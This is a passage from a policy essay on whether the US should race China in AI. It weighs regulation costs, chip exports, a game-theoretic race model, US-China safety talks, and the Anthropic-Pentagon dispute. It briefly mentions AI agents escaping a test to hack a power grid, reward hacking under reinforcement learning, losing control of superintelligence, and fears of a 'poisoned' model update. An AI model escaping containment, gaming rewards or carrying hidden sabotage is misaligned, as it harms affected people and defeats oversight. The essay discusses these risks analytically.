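3. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves. They suggested multiplying by ten, which gives 1 percent.
4. He adds another 1 percent for what safety advocates would probably ask for next, which is outside audits and a way to verify where chips are.

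If America can afford a training run ten times the size of China's, rules that raise its costs by 2 percent would reduce that to about 9.8 times (10 ÷ 1.02).

The table converts such costs into time, using Epoch's seven-month average. It assumes that the lead comes entirely from a tenfold computing advantage, and that each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time to the lead. Neither assumption is exactly right, but the results show the rough scale.

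| Change | Remaining computing advantage | Time lost from a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Rules add 1% to training costs | 9.9 times | 1 day |
| Rules add 2% | 9.8 times | 2 days |
| Rules add 10% | 9.1 times | 9 days |
| Rules double the cost | 5 times | 2 months |
| China gets enough chips to cut the advantage to 2 times | 2 times | 5 months |

Alexander's figure for training costs is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. If a training run costs $2.5 billion, the same testing adds 1 percent and the multiplied figure is 10 percent, but America would still lose only about nine days.

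Some of his details need updating. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, so they are no longer just a request. The US computing advantage may also be growing. Anthropic cites an estimate that Nvidia's chips will provide 25 times the processing power of Huawei's in 2026, although Chinese companies use Nvidia chips too. Neither change suggests that light rules would do much to reduce the US lead.

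Alexander's 1 percent estimate is weakest on delay. He includes delay in that figure on the word of unnamed people in the industry, but a company that has to wait for permission cannot always make up the lost time by spending more. The estimate is therefore convincing for rules about disclosure and testing, but is little use for judging licensing.

He also thinks that safety rules could help America stay ahead. California's law makes large developers describe how they protect their model weights, and better security makes those weights harder for Chinese spies to steal. Modest rules now might also prevent an accident that would frighten Congress into passing much harsher ones. These benefits are hard to measure, but they would not have to be large to outweigh a loss of two days.

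### Chip exports matter more

Alexander uses projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power America and China would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips to China. A safety rule would have to make training five times as expensive to reduce a tenfold advantage to a twofold one.

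American policy on chip exports to China has gone back and forth. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with export limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It later cleared the more powerful H200. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. So the worst projection had not come true, partly because Beijing had turned down some of the chips.

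The administration has since moved both to speed up chip exports and to restrict them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). But that month the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to some foreign data centers (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best Nvidia chips had been renting them abroad, a loophole that TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. The new rule took effect on November 19 (EconoTimes,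 *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

Alexander accuses some opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, of inconsistency. Sacks warned that regulation would let China win the AI race, but he also worked to loosen export controls on chips. Supporters of exports reply that sales keep China dependent on American technology and give it less reason to build its own. Alexander doubts this because China has made independence in chips a national priority and would probably buy American chips while developing its own.

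Abiri doubts that export controls on chips work. He notes that DeepSeek built a competitive model with chips Nvidia had weakened to meet the limits, reportedly for $6 million, though he concedes that the full cost was probably much higher. But one success under the controls does not show that they made no difference, and Ahmed lists them among the reasons Chinese developers may now be falling further behind. On balance, someone whose main concern is keeping America's lead should worry more about chip sales to China than about safety tests.

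### China caught up while regulating heavily

Sheehan answers defenders of deregulation by pointing to China, which he says had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and largely caught up with the United States in that time. When China's main regulation on generative AI took effect in 2023, Chinese models were far behind and seemed likely to fall further back. He credits the recovery to talent and engineering resources, and to regulators who wrote narrow rules and revised them quickly. He does not think the rules themselves caused it.

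This disproves the claim that a country that regulates AI must fall behind, but the rules clearly hurt some Chinese companies. Baidu waited about six months for approval of its chatbot, according to an account Abiri cites, and other companies gave up on generative AI. Nobody knows how Chinese companies would have done without the rules, but China might have caught up sooner.

The rules may also have been lighter than they looked. The final 2023 version dropped a plan to license all generative AI services. Abiri notes that the legal scholar Angela Zhang calls China's approach strategically lenient. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

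Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower can copy methods that already work. So China's experience is better evidence that a country can stay competitive while regulating the release of AI products than that it could keep a lead while restricting the training of new models.

### "Mutually assured deregulation"

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, goes further than Sheehan and argues that giving up safety rules to win the race is self-defeating, because if each country drops its safeguards for fear of the other, both become less safe. He says the strategy makes sense only if the lead will last, the rules would slow developers enough to matter, and the security gained by getting there first outweighs the security lost by rushing. He rejects all three assumptions.

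His evidence is strongest on how quickly rivals catch up. In Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the American lead fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. But a country that takes seven months to match each American model is still behind, and Epoch's record suggests that American developers have kept renewing their lead, even though it is short.

Abiri has much less evidence about AI for his claim that good rules needn't slow innovation, and relies heavily on other industries. For example, financial start-ups that completed a supervised testing program in Britain attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they may already have been better companies. He also notes that the median time for American regulators to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. That shows a regulator can become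 faster, but 9.9 months is longer than Sacks's estimate of the American lead. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules do harm, and cites American banking regulation whose costs fell disproportionately on small banks.

On security, Abiri mostly offers reasoning. He argues that models leak and spread, so a country that races ahead without safeguards soon gives its rivals the same dangerous abilities. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model did leak in 2023. Abiri's argument is a good one for requiring developers to protect their weights, but a weaker one for regulation in general.

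### Light rules and heavy ones

The case for deregulation is much stronger against licensing than against disclosure requirements. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, suggested in May 2026 reviewing AI models as the Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs. Sacks warned that "an FDA for AI" could make the United States lose the race. If AI reviews took as long as drug reviews, he might well be right.

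How much stricter rules would shorten the US lead depends on whether they delay the release of models or their training. A developer waiting for permission to release one model can keep training the next and can use the finished model for its own research. It loses sales, and Chinese products may win customers in the meantime, but its research continues. A 30-day review before release would therefore shorten the lead by much less than a month. Requiring permission to begin training would shorten it more, because the research itself would have to wait.

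A pause by America alone would shrink its lead more than any other rule. If Chinese developers kept going, a seven-month pause would erase the average lead. But as Alexander points out, most advocates of a pause want both countries to stop under a treaty, and if both obeyed it, the United States would stay ahead. Sacks's argument works against a pause by one country, or a treaty that China could secretly break.

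Rules on businesses that use AI can also do damage by slowing its adoption. Alexander thinks China hopes to win by putting AI into factories, drones and public services faster than America does. He therefore considers laws like Colorado's original one, which affected schools, hospitals and small companies, a bigger threat to the US lead than safety tests. Some Democrats share the administration's concern about differing state rules. In testimony to Congress, Thierer quotes Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, worrying about "a patchwork quilt of regulations". *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) discusses how AI may eventually reduce the burden by doing much of the compliance work.

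Defenders of deregulation also fear that light rules will become strict. According to a Politico report cited by Kahn, Sacks told Trump that even voluntary testing could turn into licensing in practice, and that a later administration could make the testing compulsory. The fear is reasonable because governments do expand their powers. Congress could reduce the danger by setting deadlines for reviews and requiring a new vote before officials could block more models.

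In June 2026, a secret directive took two of Anthropic's models off the market, even though the United States had few AI rules. Tech Policy Press reports that this raised alarm among foreign governments about relying on American AI. A law with published criteria and time limits might have hurt America's lead less than the directive did, because customers and developers would have known what to expect.

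## Would the United States use a lead to be careful?

A lead in AI makes the world safer only if the leader gives up part of it to test, repair or delay dangerous models. So far the federal government has given up very little. The heads of several American AI companies say they would slow down together, but they have not agreed on how.

### What it takes to spend a lead

Suppose a country is nine months ahead of its rival and has just finished a model that might be dangerous. It can spend six months testing and repairing the model before releasing it and still be three months ahead. If it releases the model immediately, it keeps the full nine-month lead, but the model is as dangerous as it would have been with no lead.

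Aschenbrenner wanted an American lead partly so that the country could use it to be careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his hope that America could "cash in" parts of its lead to get safety right, for example by doing extra alignment work once AI was rapidly improving itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out a related argument for it. Researchers may learn more about alignment from powerful models than from weak ones, and powerful models can do some of the research themselves. If so, a month of caution achieves more once models are powerful than it would have years earlier. The plan's weakness is that the country has to slow down just when it seems closest to winning.

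Using a lead is also harder than the example suggests, because the leader doesn't know exactly how far ahead it is. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by between four and 14 months. A country that thought it was nine months ahead, but was really four months ahead, would fall behind if it waited six months. Holding back a release also does nothing to prevent accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face. To prevent those, a developer would have to slow its training or its own use of the model, which would use up more of the lead.

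Companies make most of the decisions about AI development, and a company that slowed down alone could fall behind its American rivals even if the United States stayed ahead of China. American companies would have to slow down together to use the country's lead to be careful.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety rival teams would sacrifice for speed. Their model works like this:

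1. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
2. It chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own choice. They might get there by repeatedly cutting their precautions a little in response to one another.

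In the simplest case, no team knows its own ability or anyone else's, so each of *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But its AI also becomes more dangerous if it does win, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when:

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

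If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety. For two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, *s* is one half, so the chance of a disaster is 50 percent. The table applies the model's formulas to other cases and keeps *µ* at 1, which means the largest possible gap in ability is worth as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
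|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Enmity and extra competitors both raise the risk in this example. More surprisingly, knowledge does too, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut corners. Real developers know a good deal about their own models and their rivals', so they can't avoid this risk by staying ignorant. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that teams may still know little about their chances if nobody knows how hard the goal is.

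The case in which everyone knows every team's ability is the most useful for judging an American lead. In this version of the race, the most capable team always wins. If it leads the next team by *Δ*, it chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a lead of 0.3 supports a safety level of only 0.3. Doubling the lead would raise that to 0.6, but so would improving relations with China enough to halve the enmity.

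The leader in this case takes all the precautions it can without tempting its rival to overtake it. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument, but it depends on every team understanding the danger and wanting to avoid a disaster. A leader that thought the danger was imaginary would see no reason to take precautions, however large its lead.

Other assumptions are open to doubt. In the model, there is one race with one winner, only the winner can cause a disaster, every team is equally hostile to every other, and precautions always slow teams down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion page on the forum LessWrong, objects that teams need some safety to make AI that works in the real world. The commenter also suggests adding a government regulator, which could remove much of the reason to neglect safety, at least within one country.

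### What does the language of dominance prove?

Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration's AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum).

In May 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on voluntary testing, which looks like a case where he had to choose between speed and caution. Lawfare, a national security publication, reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said the order would get in the way of America's lead, but that may not have been his only reason. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people who said that several chief executives could not attend, and Fortune reported lobbying against the order.

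But his later remarks follow the same pattern. In August he said that America was ahead "by a lot", according to The Morung Express' *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that in September he accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details, and blamed warnings about the technology on unnamed "negative forces". Later that month he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If America is ahead by a lot, some delay would not end its lead. Trump instead gives the lead as a reason to avoid delay, and has not said how large a lead would be enough.

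These remarks may reveal what Trump intends, or they may be talk for voters, who like to hear that their country is winning, in which case his actions are a better guide. He signed a testing order 12 days after canceling the first one, which Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treats as a major change. His administration has also loosened controls on chip sales to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that even the United States has not consistently raced.

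Washington's actions are mixed evidence too. The June order barely reduced America's lead, because developers can decline the testing. That month's directive to Anthropic reduced it more, but it was aimed at foreign users, so it may have been meant to protect the lead. The best example of Washington giving up some of the lead is its request that OpenAI at first limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, which caused a real but small delay.

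Rendall and colleagues say the administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They note that the Department of Government Efficiency targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal in early 2025, and say the government lost most of its AI staff as a result, including people working on safety. Their criticism is slightly unfair, since the administration's Action Plan called for research on controlling AI. But it is fair to say that no senior official has described what the United States would do with a lead once it had a dangerous model, and Aschenbrenner's argument depends on that.

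Talk of dominance can also do harm even if nobody in Washington means it. Chinese officials cannot easily tell a campaign slogan from a plan, and may prepare for the worse possibility. In the race model, such talk raises *e*.

If China led at the frontier, its leaders would also have to choose whether to slow down for safety. China has never held that lead, so there is no record of what they would do. The Chinese government can already delay the release of a public model, but it uses that power mainly for censorship. American reluctance to slow down therefore weakens one argument for an American lead, but it doesn't show that China would be more willing to slow down.

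### Is China racing?

The answer affects whether it makes sense for America to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to illustrate the case for racing. If neither country races, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced.

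Suppose the danger of haste cuts the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, an invented figure. If its rival held back, a country would then do better to hold back too, for a payoff of 3, but it would still want to race if its rival raced. A mistaken belief that China is racing could therefore start a race that neither country wants.

The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Americans have made that mistake. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper he wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, describes technology companies and their leaders as "power brokers" in the supposed race. Some people who promote the story probably believe it, but others may be exaggerating the threat,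 as earlier interest groups did when they had inside information and stood to gain from confrontation. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said it was important to speed up American innovation and slow "geopolitical rivals".

Rendall and colleagues add that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. They also see much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. China's refusal of some Nvidia chips also suggests that it is not racing, since its developers' biggest shortage is computing power.

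The claim that China is racing toward superintelligence could be true even if the people who make it profit from it. A government in such a race would have good reason to hide it, so public statements are weak evidence either way. China could also put pressure on the United States without aiming for superintelligence. Its developers are trying hard to catch up with American models, and if each new model makes the next one easier to build, they could reach dangerous systems without any national plan. The evidence supports the view that China is competing for commercial and technological strength, but it doesn't show that Beijing has joined a race for lasting dominance or settle whether it would join one later.

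### Does racing raise the risk of losing control?

Rendall and colleagues argue that if the United States raced for superintelligence, it would risk losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of AI. They think losing control could be by far the worst of these.

Racing would leave less time to work on alignment and draw money and researchers away from it. Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check what developers were doing, and hostility would make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Developers also disagree about what is safe, so the outcome of a race may depend on whoever is most willing to take a risk. Leaders might knowingly accept a high chance of disaster. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat as worse than the risk of nuclear war.

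The danger of war comes partly from the belief that a lead could be permanent. China might threaten war if it thought the United States was about to gain unbeatable weapons. The authors doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power over its data centers under ordinary circumstances. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and seeing a rival's AI improve itself might cause similar fear. Most advanced chips also come from Taiwan, already the most likely place for the two countries to fight.

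Aschenbrenner would reply that a country needs a lead before it can use one to be careful. If America and China reach dangerous AI together, each will have a reason to hurry, and in the race model, too, a close contest is the most dangerous kind. Rendall and colleagues answer that his plan assumes America could reach superintelligence without provoking a war, then either persuade China to accept its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It also assumes that America would care about safety once it had won.

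Amodei's proposal to combine chip controls with common rules for American developers is a better reply to these objections, because it would avoid much of the rush at home, though not the hostility. It is much easier to defend than current policy, which has loosened both the controls and the rules.

Rendall and colleagues would prefer that the United States do more safety research and share the results. They compare this to the United States giving the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so sharing a solution to alignment would help everyone avoid an accident. But obedient AI is also more useful to a dictator, so sharing alignment methods is a harder choice than sharing information about locks.

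The paper expresses less hope for treaties that limit AI development, because countries would have to accept close monitoring and better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Washington and Beijing have started to talk about AI safety. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed at their May meeting to start government talks. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much would come of the new channels.

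At a three-day summit in Washington in September, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government writes "AI". The two countries also planned an agreement on military crisis communications. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

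Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on November 10, before another meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

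If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might think the US military was attacking them. A quick warning through an alert channel could stop them from retaliating and help them shut the agents out. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold for alerts, officials might also keep quiet about an embarrassing incident until it was too late.

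Neither the channel nor the dialogue requires anyone to slow down. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down calls for closer cooperation within days of the summit. The talks may still build trust that helps the two governments reach a later agreement, and shared testing methods could make it easier for both countries to be careful. So far, though, the talks mainly help them respond to accidents.

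### The companies' proposals for shared limits

American AI companies have shown more interest in slowing down than the president has. In September, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Trump and his allies called their worries overblown or self-serving. The charge of self-interest has some basis, since a slowdown could protect the companies already in front, but it would also reduce their sales and give smaller rivals time to catch up.

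On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

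They suggested measuring models by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and it is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. It is a single number that any developer can calculate, so it would be easier to write into an agreement than a vague term such as "superintelligence".

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that the limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. This method can make a model much better at coding or hacking without making it better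 at predicting text. The limit could therefore favor a kind of training in which capable systems often find unintended ways to earn their rewards, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

Kaplan objects to the measure, and companies could answer some of those objections by adding tests of what models can do. Enforcement is a harder problem. Four leading American developers have already weakened or dropped their promises to pause even if their competitors didn't. A shared limit would be easier to keep because a company could slow down without giving its American rivals an advantage. But any signatory could still leave when the limit became expensive.

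If Chinese developers stayed outside the agreement, American companies could pause for only a few months before losing their lead. If they could not prove by then that a model was safe, they would have to choose between falling behind and continuing without proof. An agreement that included China would avoid that choice, but private companies cannot negotiate the inspections it would need.

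## Do American checks and balances prevent abuse of AI power?

American checks and balances make it harder to abuse AI, and much harder to do so secretly, but they do not reliably prevent abuse. In 2026 an AI company refused a demand from the military, explained why in public, and sued when the government punished it. One federal court ruled for the company and another for the Pentagon.

### How pluralism is supposed to work

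Pluralism is the division of power among bodies that can block one another. A president who wanted to track his critics with AI would need a company to supply the model, Congress to fund the work, officials to carry it out and judges to allow it. Any of them might refuse, and a journalist or an employee might expose the plan. This division can therefore prevent abuse even if some of these people fail to act well.

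Most of these checks are much older than AI and would exist without any AI regulation.

| Check | What it can do | Does it depend on AI regulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Rival companies | Refuse a demand, or offer customers an alternative | No |
| Courts | Block unlawful orders | Mostly no; they rely on the Constitution and general laws |
| Congress | Cut funding, investigate, pass laws | No, though reporting rules would tell it more |
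| States | Sue companies, pass their own laws | Partly; federal preemption would limit them |
| Press | Expose abuse | Slightly; published safety frameworks give reporters something to check |
| Employees | Refuse to take part, or leak | Partly; some need legal protection to speak |

The AI rules now in force do little to strengthen even the checks that depend partly on AI regulation. For example, California protects safety staff who warn of catastrophic dangers, but an engineer who reported that a model was tracking protesters would have to rely on other laws for protection.

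### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

The best test of these checks so far is a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

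In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

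The Pentagon's main objection was that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If his account is right, he had good reason to worry, because commanders cannot wait for a company's permission during a battle.

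Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if it didn't agree by 5 p.m. on February 27. Congress created that label for the danger that an adversary might sabotage a national security system. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant declaring Anthropic essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

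### How the government responded

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to the military.

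Michael wrote the formal paperwork afterward, a four-page memorandum dated March 2 that cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. But the government also wanted Anthropic's technology. By April, the National Security Agency had begun using the company's Mythos model, according to news reports cited in the court's order.

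### What the courts decided

Hegseth had acted under two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defense procurement law, Section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures on March 26 | Refused to pause the designation on April 8 |
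| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
| Central finding | The government punished Anthropic for its speech | The Pentagon had enough evidence of a security risk |
| What it leaves the Pentagon free to do | Choose another supplier | Remove Claude and bar it from defense work |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The government then argued that the company might hand over a "poisoned" update. Lin did reject Anthropic's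 claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The judges in Washington deferred more to the Pentagon. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Katsas later wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Rao joined his opinion, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

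On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case against the Department of War. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

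### Did the checks work?

The optimistic reading is that a company refused the military, kept operating, and persuaded a judge to block a presidential order within a month. The Clearinghouse lists supporting briefs from people and groups with little else in common, including employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, and the libertarian Cato Institute. A Chinese company would have much less room to do this, because China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations to assist the state's intelligence work and Chinese courts answer to the Party.

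On the pessimistic reading, the government punished a company within a day of its public refusal, and an appeals court upheld part of the punishment. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Most companies cannot afford to lose billions of dollars while they wait for a judge, so some may give in without anyone knowing. Congress did little. The law required Hegseth to explain the designation to congressional committees. He did not say in his letters whether he had considered milder measures, and the committees did not ask for more information.

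The Pentagon's defenders say it wasn't punishing speech. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Pluralism also gives voters a reason to distrust a private company with a veto over an elected government. But these are arguments for changing suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer said the Pentagon had chosen the designation over a milder measure because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The need for speed doesn't explain why contractors had to stop buying Claude for unrelated civilian work.

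Even a complete victory for Anthropic would protect its right to refuse without protecting Americans from surveillance. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it. Amodei privately dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

Having several AI companies stops any one of them from controlling the technology, but it also gives the government more chances to find a willing supplier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each company has a 70 percent chance of refusing an abusive request. The request fails 70 percent of the time if there is one capable company, but only 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵) if there are five that decide independently, because all five must refuse.

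A company's refusal also works only before it hands over the model. Anthropic's restrictions were promises in a contract. The company could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it had no direct way to know if the military broke those promises.

### What surveillance law allows

A contract that permits "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does. American surveillance law mostly restricts how the government collects information, and places far fewer limits on how it may analyze what it already has.

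In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches generally requires police to get a warrant before obtaining a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. But agencies can buy similar information from data brokers. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought phone location data and did not believe it needed a warrant. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop such purchases without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it.

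Intelligence agencies have also collected foreigners' communications, including their messages with Americans, without individual warrants under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In 2024 the House voted on whether to require a warrant to search those messages for information about an American. The proposal failed in a 212–212 tie.

Lawmakers wrote the rules on government surveillance when analyzing data took a lot of labor. If an analyst needs a day to piece together one person's movements, purchases and posts, doing the same for a million people would take about 4,000 analysts a full year. AI could do most of that work quickly and cheaply, using data the government had obtained legally. This supports Anthropic's argument that a ban on unlawful surveillance is not enough.

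To close this gap, Congress would have to change surveillance law, for example by requiring the government to get a warrant before it buys location data or uses AI to build profiles of Americans who are not suspected of a crime. The AI rules that Trump revoked would not have closed it, because they dealt with dangerous models and not with the government's use of personal data, and the state frontier laws don't close it either.

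### How strong are American institutions now?

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, publishes the most detailed measurements of democracy. Typically, five or more experts on a country separately score each of dozens of features, such as media censorship and judicial independence. V-Dem combines their scores into indices from 0 to 1. Its Liberal Democracy Index is the most relevant to abuse of power because it covers civil liberties and checks on a country's leaders as well as elections.

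The United States' democracy score from V-Dem fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, with a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62 for 2025. The country now ranks 51st of 179. Of more than 25,000 yearly scores since 1789, only 36 showed a larger one-year drop. The decline came mainly from weaker rule of law, freedom of expression and constraints on the executive. China has scored about 0.04 in recent editions, and *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) places it in the lowest group, with North Korea and Myanmar.

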